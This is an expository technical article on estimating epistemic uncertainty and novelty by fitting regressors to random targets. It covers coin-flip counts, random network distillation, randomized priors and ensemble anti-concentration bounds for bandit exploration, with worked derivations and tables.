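# Uncertainty estimates from ensembles of regressors trained on random targets

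## Uncertainty, novelty and regression on random targets

Random-target regression is a family of methods for estimating how well training data covers a given input. A fitted model returns a prediction for any input, and the prediction alone does not show whether the input resembles the training data. These methods therefore train one or more extra models on a meaningless target, such as random noise or the output of an untrained neural network, and examine how those models behave on the new input. Researchers use the result to estimate uncertainty and measure novelty, mostly in programs that have to decide what to try next.

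### Regression, features and ensembles

Regression means fitting a function, called a regressor, that predicts a number or a vector of numbers from an input, such as the price of a flat from its floor area. The regressors discussed here minimise squared loss, the squared gap between prediction and true value, summed over the training examples. Suppose three flats with identical descriptions sold for 200, 220 and 270 thousand. The regressor must predict the same price for all three, and the total squared loss is smallest when it predicts their mean, 230 thousand. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) restates the general result that, under squared loss, the best single prediction is the mean of one's beliefs and its expected loss is their variance. Much of the theory of noise targets relies on the fact that the best prediction is the mean.

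Features are the numbers that represent an input to the regressor. For a flat, they might be area, storey and distance to the station. A linear regressor predicts a weighted sum of the features. In a neural network, the earlier layers compute the features and the last layer takes the weighted sum. The regressor cannot distinguish two flats with the same features, even if one is badly damaged, so any measure of novelty depends on the features used.

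An ensemble is a set of regressors built for the same task that differ in some random respect, often their starting weights. The ensemble's disagreement is the spread of their predictions for a given input. Five such regressors might predict prices between 228 and 232 thousand for an ordinary flat, but between 90 and 400 thousand for a converted lighthouse.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more data is collected, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself and is not reduced by more data of the same kind. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys attempts to formalize this distinction. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates it with a coin. If heads and tails come up equally often,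 one's belief about the coin's bias narrows around one half as the tosses accumulate, but the result of the next toss remains uncertain. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to keep tossing. A program that sought out aleatoric uncertainty could toss coins forever, because further tosses would not reduce it.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin in flight could predict the toss better than chance, so some of the aleatoric uncertainty would be epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, adds that measuring further features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice. For example, the spread between 200 and 270 thousand looks like noise if the data don't record which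 flats need a new roof.

Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and call current usage incoherent. They say that different authors have defined epistemic uncertainty through data density, information gain and variance, which are different quantities. They instead start from a decision and its loss, define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, and ask how much of that uncertainty further data would remove. This criticism is relevant to random-target methods because a score that measures how rare an input was in training does not necessarily measure how much the estimate for that input could still change.

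### Why a meaningless target can work

There is one class of models in which epistemic uncertainty has an exact formula, and it shows why the labels can be dispensable. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Two ingredients specify it: a mean function, and a covariance function k that gives how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Conditioning on exact measurements at a set of inputs X leaves, at a new input x, the variance

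k(x, x) − k(x, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ k(X, x).

If a process has variance 1 everywhere, a single measurement reduces the variance to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 at an input whose covariance with the measured one is 0.9. Where the covariance is 0.1, the variance drops only to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99.

The measured value does not enter this calculation. It changes the mean of the posterior (the distribution after conditioning on the data) but not the variance. The same holds for the Bayesian linear regression that Osband and colleagues use as their reference case. If the covariance function and noise level are fixed in advance, uncertainty depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their values, so invented labels work as well as real ones for estimating it. For ordinary neural networks the argument is only approximate, because training on different labels produces different features, which change which inputs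 count as close.

Invented labels also have the practical advantage that the right answer is available at every input. A price model's error on an unsold flat cannot be computed, because there is no price to compare with. If the target is noise, the right answer is zero on average, and if it is a random network, running the network gives the answer. The regressor also cannot rely on regularities in the housing market to predict these labels. It can be right only where it has been trained, or close enough for the training to carry over, so its behaviour elsewhere reveals missing data.

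A regressor with the same architecture as a random target network could in principle copy it exactly and be right everywhere. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) raises this possibility and answers it with an experiment on images of handwritten digits, in which ordinary gradient training did not generalise that far. This result concerns the networks and training methods people use, and does not rule out that a better optimiser could copy the target. The paper also cites earlier work in which the target was the constant zero, which suggests that the randomness can come from a network's starting weights instead of the target.

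### Three constructions

The methods differ in where the randomness enters and in what one reads off at the end.

| Target | What is random | Label on a repeat visit to the same input | What one reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Every label | A fresh draw | Size of the prediction |
| Fixed random network | The target network's weights, drawn once | The same as before | Error of the imitation |
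| Real labels | Each member's starting weights, or a random function added to it | Another real observation | Disagreement between members |

Noise targets are the easiest to check by hand. In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) use a coin flip, +1 or −1, as the regression target for each visit to an input. Squared loss pushes the regressor towards the mean of the flips at that input. After one visit the mean is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After two visits the four equally likely means are −1, 0, 0 and 1, whose average square is 1/2. After n visits the expected square is 1/n, so the squared prediction estimates the inverse of the visit count. A single square is a very noisy estimate, so they flip d coins per visit and average the d squared predictions, which divides the variance of the estimate by d.

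In *Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration* (2021), Ash, Zhang and colleagues present a method called ACB, which draws the labels from a Gaussian distribution instead and takes the largest absolute prediction in an ensemble. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) applies the coin-flip version to language models. It estimates visit counts for states in a model's reasoning, where nearly every internal representation may be unique and exact counts are uninformative.

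The size of the prediction can be a misleading measure of novelty. A network fitted to noise that averages zero tends to return values near zero on inputs very unlike its training data, so those inputs would appear thoroughly familiar. Lobel and colleagues report this tendency and counter it by adding the output of a frozen random network, scaled so that a new input starts with a count of about one.

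Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, trains a predictor network to imitate a fixed, randomly initialised target network and measures novelty by the squared gap between their outputs. Repeated visits to an input bring the same label, so the error shrinks, but the labels do not average out and the prediction does not shrink towards zero. Because the target is a deterministic function of the input, label noise cannot inflate the error. The drawback is a loss of scale. Lobel and colleagues object that the error is an unnormalised distance, and that how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on the details of training. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to get both properties by sampling the target network's output from a normal distribution, which makes the labels part fixed function and part noise.

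The remaining construction keeps the real labels. In a deep ensemble, the members are neural networks that start from different random weights and train on the same task. Osband and colleagues add a fixed random function to each member and train the rest of the member so that the sum fits the data. Given enough capacity and training, the members agree on inputs they have seen. On other inputs, nothing forces the trained part to cancel out the random function, so the members can disagree. The added function matters most when the labels barely vary. For example, if every reward so far has been zero, an ordinary ensemble may predict zero everywhere and show no disagreement.

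When every real label is zero, the trained part of an ensemble member has to cancel that member's random function, which is the same task as imitating a random network with the sign reversed. Burda and colleagues noted this link between the two constructions when they presented RND.

### How the work developed

Osband and colleagues at DeepMind published their random added functions in June 2018, and Burda and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Edinburgh followed with RND in October. RND spread quickly because of its results in video games, with little theory behind it at first. In 2020, *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, by Ciosek and colleagues, showed that estimates obtained by fitting random functions never understate the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm, and that they converge to zero as data accumulate. Ash and colleagues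 arrived at noise targets from bandit theory in 2021, and described the underlying statistical fact as well known. In 2026, *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, by Zanger, Wu and colleagues, proved that for infinitely wide networks the expected squared RND error equals the variance of a deep ensemble, up to a constant factor.

RND remains in use. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) uses it to reward a small language model for novel correct solutions to mathematics problems, and reports a mean score of 48.9 over five benchmarks. The underlying training method alone scored 45.6, or 47.3 with four times as many steps. Replacing RND with the elliptical width defined below, a bonus computed directly from feature counts and correlations, gave 48.1, which is too close to 48.9 to say much about which novelty measure is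 better.

### Exploration and the bandit problem

Much of the theory comes from a deliberately simple model of exploration, the multi-armed bandit problem. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes an algorithm that chooses one of several options in each round and receives a reward from that option's fixed but unknown distribution. The algorithm does not observe the rewards that the other options would have given. The name comes from a gambler facing slot machines that look alike but pay differently. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

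Always picking the option with the best average so far does badly. If one slot machine pays out 60% of the time and another 50%, and a gambler tries each once, then in one run out of five the better machine fails and the worse one pays. The better machine's average then stays at zero while the other's stays above zero, so the gambler never returns to the better machine. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents optimism as the remedy. An optimistic algorithm adds a bonus to each option's estimated value, larger when the estimate is more uncertain, and chooses the option with the highest total. For separate options, the usual bonus is proportional to 1/√n after n trials. The bandit problem gives a precise test for an uncertainty estimate. If the bonus is smaller than the error in the estimated value, the algorithm can stop trying a good option,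 and if the bonus is much larger, the algorithm wastes rounds on bad ones.

When options share features, a trial of one gives information about the others. In the linear bandit, the expected reward is a weighted sum of an option's features x. The standard bonus is proportional to the elliptical width √(x′S⁻¹x), where S is the sum of the outer products xx′ of the features seen so far, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. For example, if the option (1, 0) has been tried 99 times and the identity matrix is added, S is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the width is 0.1 for (1, 0) and 1 for the untried option (0, 1).

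In reinforcement learning, actions also affect which situations come next, and researchers usually add the bonus to the reward. The features may come from a neural network with more than a million parameters. If each parameter contributes one feature, the matrix S has more than a trillion entries, too many to store and invert at every step. Ash and colleagues replace S with 128 weight vectors, each fitted to noise.

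## How fitting random noise measures distance from the data

The predictions of a linear regressor trained on noise contain no information about rewards, but how far they typically are from zero depends on which inputs it trained on. If the noise is standard normal, the prediction at an input with features x is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation exactly equal to the elliptical width √(x′S⁻¹x). This holds only if the training data include a few artificial examples. Without them, the estimate fails in directions that have no data.

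### The covariance of the fitted weights

Suppose a program has seen n inputs with features x₁, …, xₙ, each a list of d numbers. For each input it draws a label yᵢ from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. It then fits a weight vector w by ridge regression, which minimises squared loss plus a penalty on large weights:

Σ(xᵢ′w − yᵢ)² + λ|w|².

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so Σxᵢ(xᵢ′w − yᵢ) + λw = 0. Collecting the terms in w gives Sw = Σxᵢyᵢ, where S = λI + Σxᵢxᵢ′, and therefore

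w = S⁻¹Σxᵢyᵢ.

The labels have mean zero, so w does too. Because the labels are independent and have variance 1, the sum Σxᵢyᵢ has covariance Σxᵢxᵢ′, which equals S − λI. Multiplying a random vector by S⁻¹ multiplies its covariance by S⁻¹ on both sides, so

Cov(w) = S⁻¹(S − λI)S⁻¹ = S⁻¹ − λS⁻².

The elliptical width requires a covariance of S⁻¹, but ridge regression gives S⁻¹ − λS⁻², which has an unwanted second term. Suppose a feature appears alone, with value 1, in n of the inputs. The corresponding entry of S is λ + n, and the variance of the fitted weight is n/(λ + n)². For large n this is close to the desired 1/(λ + n), but for n = 0 it is zero. With no examples to affect the weight, the penalty sets it to zero, so the regressor predicts zero in that direction whatever the labels. An optimistic algorithm using these predictions as a bonus would therefore give no bonus to an option it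 had never tried.

Ash and colleagues avoid this with a warm start. Before any real data arrive, they add d artificial examples, one for each feature. The example for feature i has the value √λ in that feature and zero in the others, and its label is another standard normal draw. They drop the penalty when fitting the noise, because the outer products of the artificial examples already add up to λI. If z is the vector of artificial labels, the fitted weights are

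w = S⁻¹(√λ z + Σxᵢyᵢ).

The expression in brackets has covariance λI + Σxᵢxᵢ′, which is S itself, so

Cov(w) = S⁻¹SS⁻¹ = S⁻¹.

The prediction x′w then has variance x′S⁻¹x. It is normal because it is a weighted sum of independent normal labels.

Ridge regression differs from the warm start only in the artificial labels. Its penalty λ|w|² is the squared loss on the same d artificial examples with every label set to zero. Zero labels set the regressor's answer to zero in every direction before it sees any real inputs, while random labels leave the answer uncertain until real inputs arrive.

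The derivation also assumes that the labels are independent of the features. A bandit algorithm can violate this because it uses the predictions to decide what to try next, so early labels influence later features. Ash and colleagues describe a version of ACB that restores the exact normal distribution by redrawing every label in every round, but it requires refitting each regressor to the whole history. Another version needs less computation because it draws each label once and keeps it. However, an option whose labels happen to average near zero then gets a small bonus, and the algorithm may neglect it for a long time. While it does, it draws no new labels for that option that would correct the error.

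### Two worked examples

Suppose λ = 1 and three options share no features, so their feature vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the program has tried them 99, 3 and 0 times, S is diagonal with entries 100, 4 and 1. The widths are 1/√100 = 0.1, 1/√4 = 0.5 and 1/√1 = 1, so the untried option gets ten times the bonus of the one tried 99 times. In general, when options share no features, one tried n times has width 1/√(λ + n), which is close to the usual 1/√n but finite at n = 0.

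The second example returns to the two-feature bandit in which the program has tried only (1, 0), 99 times, so that S has diagonal entries 100 and 1. A new option with features (0.6, 0.8) has squared width

0.6²/100 + 0.8²/1 = 0.0036 + 0.64 = 0.6436,

and so a width of about 0.80. Nearly all of it comes from the second feature, about which the program has no data. Without the warm start, the weight on that feature would be exactly zero and the prediction would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, thirteen times too small. One trial of the new option would reduce its width to 0.63, since each trial changes a squared width v to v/(1 + v).

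The inverse of the squared width can be read as an effective number of trials. For (0.6, 0.8) it is 1.55. The warm start contributes 1 of this, so the 99 trials of (1, 0) count as about half a trial of (0.6, 0.8).

A single regressor isn't enough to estimate the width, because its prediction is one draw from a distribution whose standard deviation is the width, and about 8% of such draws lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero. Averaging the squared predictions of M independent regressors gives an unbiased estimate of the squared width, with a relative standard error of √(2/M). For the 128 regressors that Ash and colleagues use in video games, that error is 12.5%. ACB instead takes the largest absolute prediction, to guard against underestimating the width.

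### A random starting point in place of the warm start

Artificial examples are awkward for a program that trains on a stream of data, because it has to keep replaying them. An equivalent method draws a random weight vector w₀ for each regressor, with variance 1/λ in every coordinate, and penalises distance from w₀ instead of distance from zero:

Σ(xᵢ′w − yᵢ)² + λ|w − w₀|².

This works because, with w₀ written as z/√λ, the penalty λ(wⱼ − zⱼ/√λ)² for each coordinate j equals (√λ wⱼ − zⱼ)², the squared loss on the artificial example for feature j. The two methods therefore minimise the same function and return the same weights. In a direction with no data, w stays at w₀ and the prediction has the intended standard deviation, 1/√λ. The match is exact only if the variance of w₀ is 1/λ. With any other variance v, the standard deviation in unseen directions would be √v regardless of λ. Ash and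 colleagues use a penalty of this form when they extend ACB to neural networks.

Osband and colleagues prove a closely related result for real labels. In Bayesian linear regression with Gaussian noise, adding fresh noise to the labels and fitting the weights with a penalty on their distance from w₀, a random draw from the prior, gives an exact sample from the posterior. The fitted weights are linear in the labels and in w₀, so they are the sum of the posterior mean, which comes from the real labels and the prior mean, and a random part with the posterior covariance. ACB fits only the random part. *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2019) instead adds random pseudo-rewards to the history of real rewards, so a single fit supplies both the estimate and the perturbation that drives exploration.

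An ensemble can also keep the random starting point and leave out the label noise. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, train ensembles this way on real labels, penalising each member's distance from its own random draw. They prove that, when the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian, the ensemble has the correct mean but generally too little variance. In the notation used here, its covariance is λS⁻², the term missing from ridge regression on noise. The table gives the resulting standard deviations for a separate option when λ = 1.

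| Trials | Noise labels, no random start | Random start, no label noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The squares of the middle columns add up to the square of the last. Almost all the spread comes from label noise for options that have been tried many times, and all of it comes from the random start for untried options. A random start alone gives the right width before the first trial, but the width then shrinks like 1/(1 + n) instead of 1/√(1 + n). Pearce and colleagues prove a corresponding exception to their result, in which the variance is correct for parameters that don't affect the fit to the training data but may affect new predictions. They argue that neural networks partly satisfy this condition, which would make the underestimate less severe than in a small linear model.

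### The cost of computing the width directly

LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits, needs no random labels because it computes the elliptical width from the matrix. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) uses it to choose articles for the Yahoo front page. The algorithm estimates each article's expected payoff by ridge regression on past clicks and adds a bonus of α√(x′S⁻¹x), with λ = 1. On a dataset of more than 33 million events, it obtained 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the features.

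If the payoffs are independent given the features and α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), the estimate is off by more than the bonus with probability at most δ. For δ = 5%, α is about 2.36, though Li and colleagues warn that the formula may give a larger α than necessary in practice. They also give a Bayesian interpretation, in which the width is the posterior standard deviation of the expected payoff. One more observation at x reduces the entropy of the weights, a measure of how uncertain they are, by ½ ln(1 + x′S⁻¹x). This is 0.35, 0.11 and 0.005 for the options tried 0, 3 and 99 times, so another trial reduces the uncertainty more for options with a larger width.

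The difficulty is the size of S. Updating its inverse after each observation takes on the order of d² operations, and inverting it from scratch on the order of d³. With a million features and four bytes per entry, the matrix takes up four terabytes and ACB's 128 weight vectors about half a gigabyte. Computing one bonus takes about 128 million multiplications with the ensemble and a trillion with the matrix. The ensemble loses this advantage when there are few features. With 50 features, the inverse has 2,500 entries and the ensemble 6,400, so LinUCB is the better choice.

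The ensemble saves time only if the program can fit its regressors quickly. Ash and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples and only approximates the least-squares solution. They acknowledge that they cannot show an overall improvement on LinUCB's d² operations per option in each round with the settings their theory requires. The ensemble certainly saves memory, but whether it also saves time depends on approximate fits being good enough. Approximate fits are fairly safe in one respect. If full-batch gradient descent starts from w₀ and stops early, the spread of the predictions is too large rather than too small, because part of the random start remains even at familiar inputs.

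Noise is also an unusually hard target for gradient descent on small batches, because the labels in one batch say nothing about those in the next. Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, address this problem. Their aim is to put error bars on the predictions of trained networks. They approximate a network by a linear model with one feature per network weight, and draw from that model's posterior by fitting noise with a random starting point, a technique they trace to a 2010 paper by Papandreou and Yuille. To make the fit easier, they move all the randomness into the penalty:

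Σ(xᵢ′w)² + λ|w − w₀ − (1/λ)Σxᵢyᵢ|².

Setting the gradient to zero gives Sw = λw₀ + Σxᵢyᵢ, the same solution as before. The program can compute the gradient of the penalty exactly, so batches no longer contain random labels. The gradients are always less noisy at the start of training, but near the end they are less noisy only if the data weakly determine the weights. Antorán and colleagues apply this method to an image classifier with 11 million weights without storing a covariance matrix, which suggests that fitting noise is practical at sizes where LinUCB is not.

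Their work also exposes a weakness that the ensemble inherits from the elliptical width. The derivatives used as features have arbitrary scales, but the same λ applies to all of them. Multiplying a feature by 10 leaves the width of an option tried 99 times at about 0.1, but raises the width of an untried option from 1 to 10. The choice of units therefore affects which unfamiliar inputs get the largest widths. Antorán and colleagues remove this dependence by dividing each feature by its typical size in the training data.

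### Coin flips and visit counts

Nothing in the covariance derivation requires normal labels. It uses only their independence, their mean of zero and their variance of one, and coin flips of +1 and −1 have these properties too. Only the shape of the prediction's distribution changes. Lobel and colleagues show that coin flips are in fact the best choice for estimating visit counts. If m is the mean of n labels, m² has expected value 1/n for any such distribution, and its variance is

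2/n² + (κ − 3)/n³,

where κ is the average fourth power of a label. For normal labels κ = 3 and the variance is 2/n². For coin flips κ = 1, the lowest value possible for a variable with mean zero and variance one, and the variance is 2/n² − 2/n³.

Using coin flips instead of normal labels reduces the variance mostly at low counts. After one visit, the squared mean of the coin flips is always 1, so its variance is 0, while the squared mean of normal labels has a variance of 2. After two visits the variances are 0.25 and 0.5, and after a hundred they differ by 1%. Lobel and colleagues flip 20 coins per visit in their experiments. With that many, an ideal regressor would estimate the inverse count of an input visited three times, 1/3, with a standard error of 0.086.

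They also show that when a linear regressor is trained on coin flips without a penalty, its expected squared prediction at x is x′(Σxᵢxᵢ′)⁻¹x, the squared elliptical width with λ = 0. When every input has its own feature, this is one over the number of visits to x. When inputs share features, it is in effect a weighted sum of inverse counts, one for each perpendicular direction in which the data vary, with weights that depend on how far x extends in each direction.

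For images, Lobel and colleagues replace the linear regressor with a neural network, the Coin Flip Network. Earlier methods derived approximate counts, called pseudocounts, from models of how probable each image is. Such a model must output normalised probabilities, raise an image's probability each time the image appears, and update exactly once per visit. Regression on coin flips has none of these restrictions, so the network can train on batches and reuse old examples. Uniform sampling would select each input in proportion to its visit count, so Lobel and colleagues sample inputs with low estimated counts more often. In the long run, each visit to a given input still has equal weight, so the average of that input's flips stays unbiased.

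They tested the counts on images of a 42 × 42 grid, where the true number of visits to each cell is known. After 100,000 steps, the network's bonuses were close to the true 1/√n. PixelCNN, an image probability model, assigned the same bonus to cells visited once and cells visited 25 times. The RND bonus followed the counts more loosely and fell faster than 1/√n for frequently visited cells. The methods ranked the same way in a taxi game where a random player reached about 6,500 distinct states. In both tests the program could return to exactly the same image many times, so they don't show how well the estimates work when almost every input is new.

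In another experiment, similar to the "random start, no label noise" column of the table above, Lobel and colleagues kept the frozen random network that they add to the regressor's output but replaced every coin flip with zero. States seen for the first time still received a high bonus, while those visited more than once received almost none. The random network can therefore mark a state as new, but the noisy labels make the bonus decline gradually with further visits.

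Averaging the flips requires access to old visits, so the method uses a lot of memory. If the program discards old examples of a common state, the network may forget them and treat the state as new. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, Lobel and colleagues kept up to 20 million examples and reserved 160 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 for their other experiments, although keeping 5 million still worked fairly well. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) nevertheless uses the Coin Flip Network to estimate how often a language model's training has already covered a given prompt and response, on the grounds that probability-based pseudocounts are impractical for language models.

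## Anti-concentration: avoiding estimates that are too small by chance

A regressor trained on noise can predict a value close to zero by chance, which makes an unfamiliar input look familiar. For a program that explores, underestimating uncertainty is worse than overestimating it. An overestimate leads the program to try the option, and the new data lower the estimate, but the program may never collect the data that would correct an underestimate.

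Anti-concentration is a guarantee against estimates that are too small. For a chosen fraction c of the true width and a small failure probability δ, it requires

P(estimate ≥ c × width) ≥ 1 − δ.

In this setting, concentration keeps the estimate from being too large. *Comparison and anti-concentration bounds for maxima of Gaussian random vectors* (2013) defines the two terms more generally. A concentration inequality limits the probability that a random quantity lands far from some point, usually its mean, and an anti-concentration inequality limits the probability that it lands close to a given point. For an uncertainty estimate, the point to avoid is zero. A normal prediction with mean zero is more likely to land in an interval centered at zero than in any other interval of the same length.

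### One regressor, and the mean of several

Let Z be a regressor's prediction divided by the true width, so that Z is standard normal. Its absolute value is below 1 with probability 68%, below 0.5 with probability 38% and below 0.1 with probability 8%. In a bandit with 50 untried options, a program that uses one regressor would on average give four options less than a tenth of the bonus they should have.

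Some algorithms can tolerate estimates that are sometimes too small. Ash and colleagues note that perturbed-history exploration relies on a single regressor, whose prediction only has to be large with some constant probability. That algorithm draws fresh noise in every round, so an option with an unlucky draw soon gets another. A regressor that keeps its old labels doesn't redraw their noise, so the effect of an unlucky draw can persist.

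Averaging the predictions of several regressors makes estimates that are too small more likely. The predictions have random signs and cancel, so the mean of M independent predictions has a standard deviation of 1/√M widths. With 8 regressors, the mean lies within half a width of zero 84% of the time, compared with 38% for one regressor. With 128, it lies within a tenth of a width of zero 74% of the time. Averaging helps when the predictions estimate a real quantity, but the correct prediction here is zero, so the mean gets closer to zero as regressors are added. Only the sizes of the predictions carry information about the width, so a program has to take their absolute values or squares before combining them.

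### A lower bound for the maximum

ACB uses the largest of the M absolute predictions, which is small only if all M are small. This is unlikely when the predictions are independent. We can bound its probability using a simple upper bound on the probability that a single |Z| is at most c.

Polya, in *Remarks on Computing the Probability Integral in One and Two Dimensions*, gives a geometric proof of such a bound. Let two independent standard normal variables be the coordinates of a point in the plane. Both are within c of zero if the point falls in a square of side 2c around the origin, so the square has probability P(|Z| ≤ c)². The density in the plane depends only on the distance from the origin and decreases with it. Among all regions with the square's area, 4c², the disc centred on the origin therefore has the highest probability, because replacing the square's corners with the parts of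 the disc outside the square moves area inwards, where the density is higher. The disc has radius r = 2c/√π, and a point falls within r of the origin with probability 1 − exp(−r²/2). Hence

P(|Z| ≤ c) ≤ √(1 − exp(−2c²/π)).

Polya shows that the right-hand side overestimates the probability by less than 0.71%. *An Approximation to the Probability Integral* (Williams, 1946) gives the same formula, but its abstract prints the inequality sign backwards. At c = 1, the exact probability is 0.683 and the formula gives 0.686.

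*Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (2026) uses a simpler argument, in which the disc passes through the square's corners and so contains the whole square. This avoids comparing densities but raises the bound at c = 1 to 0.795.

The rest of the proof, which Ash and colleagues take from Tu (2017), in *upper and lower tails gaussian maxima*, is short. Independence means that the probabilities multiply:

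P(max |Z| ≤ c) = P(|Z| ≤ c)^M ≤ (1 − exp(−2c²/π))^(M/2).

Since 1 − x is never more than exp(−x), this is at most

exp(−(M/2) exp(−2c²/π)).

Setting the last expression equal to δ and solving for c gives the lemma. With probability at least 1 − δ,

max |Z| ≥ √(π/2) √(log(M/2) − log log(1/δ)),

where the logarithms are natural. The lemma guarantees nothing unless M is more than 2 log(1/δ), which is about 6 for δ = 5%.

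### How many regressors are enough

Solving the lemma for M shows that M = 2 log(1/δ) exp(2c²/π) regressors are enough to reach c widths with probability 1 − δ. The exact number needed is the smallest M for which P(|Z| ≤ c)^M is at most δ. The table compares the two values of M for δ = 5%.

| Level the maximum should reach | Regressors needed, exact | Regressors according to the lemma |
|---|---|---|
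| Half the width | 4 | 8 |
| The width | 8 | 12 |
| Twice the width | 65 | 77 |
| Three times the width | 1,109 | 1,845 |

The difference between 8 and 12 comes from replacing 1 − x with exp(−x), which is loose when x is 0.53, as it is here. Polya's inequality on its own also gives 8. At three widths, however, Polya's inequality causes most of the gap, because its exponent, 2c²/π, grows faster than the c²/2 of the true normal tail.

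The number of regressors needed grows much more slowly with the required reliability than with the level the estimate must reach. Reducing the failure probability from 5% to one in a million raises the exact number needed to reach the width from 8 to 37, whereas doubling the level and keeping the failure probability at 5% raises it from 8 to 65.

When a program makes many decisions, the guarantee must hold for all of them. To keep the probability of any failure in T rounds to at most δ, it is enough that each round fails with probability at most δ/T, so M grows with log(T/δ). For 10,000 rounds and δ = 5%, the exact calculation gives 32 regressors and the lemma gives 47. Ash and colleagues need this lower bound only for the best option, so the ensemble size does not depend on the number of options.

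Their theorem has the right order of growth in T, but the constant in their appendix is too small. The appendix sets the ensemble size M to log(2T/δ), which is 13 in this example. All 13 predictions fall below the width in 0.7% of rounds, or about 70 of the 10,000. Using 4 log(T/δ) regressors, which is 49 here, satisfies the lemma and guarantees 1.04 widths. Someone who copied the appendix's formula into a program would get an ensemble about a quarter of the size that the proof requires.

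### The upper bound and the price of a large ensemble

The maximum grows with M, so a large ensemble exaggerates the width everywhere. Tu bounds this in two steps. Since |Z| is the larger of Z and −Z, the maximum over M absolute values is a maximum over N = 2M normal variables. For any s > 0, the exponential of s times the largest variable is at most the sum of the exponentials of s times each of them, and each term of the sum has mean exp(s²/2). If E is the expected maximum, it follows by Jensen's inequality that exp(sE) ≤ N exp(s²/2), or E ≤ (log N)/s + s/2. The best choice, s = √(2 log N), gives

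E ≤ √(2 log(2M)).

A standard concentration inequality for Gaussian maxima adds that the maximum exceeds its expectation by more than √(2 log(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

max |Z| ≤ √2 (√log(2M) + √log(1/δ)).

For M = 128 and δ = 5%, this upper bound is 5.8 widths and the lower bound is 2.19. The exact values are 3.54 and 2.27, so the upper bound is much looser. Adding up the 128 probabilities that a single prediction is too large gives 3.55, close to the exact upper value. The lower bound also changes less with δ. For 128 regressors and a δ of one in a million, it falls only to 1.55, while the upper bound rises to 8.6. Tu attributes this difference to the fact that the maximum cannot go below zero but has no upper limit.

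The median of the maximum is 0.67 widths for one regressor, 1.73 for 8, 2.30 for 32 and 2.78 for 128. Going from 8 regressors to 128 takes sixteen times as much computation and makes the typical bonus 1.6 times larger. A program could get the same increase by multiplying the bonus by 1.6. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) makes the same point about a related algorithm, that a larger ensemble raises the effective noise level but requires more computation, while scaling up the noise raises it without extra computation.

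The better reason to use a large ensemble is that it gives a steadier estimate. Ash and colleagues tested ensembles of 1 to 256 regressors on a bandit with 50 options, where one option had a mean reward of 0.75 and the others 0.25. Regret fell as the ensemble grew, up to a point. They chose the bonus multiplier separately for each ensemble size, from seven values between 0.01 and 10, so the larger ensembles probably did not do better just because their bonuses were larger. In video games, too, agents that pursued only the bonus tended to score higher with larger ensembles, whose bonuses were more stable.

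### Is a maximum necessary?

Squaring also removes the signs. The root mean square of M predictions, √((Z₁² + … + Z_M²)/M) in units of the width, is small only if nearly all of the predictions are small. The next table gives the probability that each summary falls below a given level. In the last row, the root mean square is multiplied by 1.81 to give it the same median as the maximum.

| Estimate | Below a tenth of the width | Below half the width | Below the width |
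|---|---|---|---|
| One absolute prediction | 8% | 38% | 68% |
| Absolute mean of 8 | 22% | 84% | 99.5% |
| Root mean square of 8 | under 0.001% | 1.9% | 57% |
| Maximum of 8 | under 0.001% | 0.05% | 4.7% |
| Root mean square of 8, times 1.81 | under 0.001% | 0.03% | 3.6% |

When the root mean square is scaled up to have the same median as the maximum, it is less likely than the maximum to be too small. It is also less likely to be much too large, with a 95th percentile of 2.52 widths compared with 2.73 for the maximum. Without scaling, the maximum is less likely to fall below half the width (0.05% against 1.9%), but only because it is typically larger. The maximum's only statistical advantage is therefore a built-in safety factor, which a program can also get by scaling the root mean square. For example, twice the root mean square of six regressors reaches the width with probability 96%.

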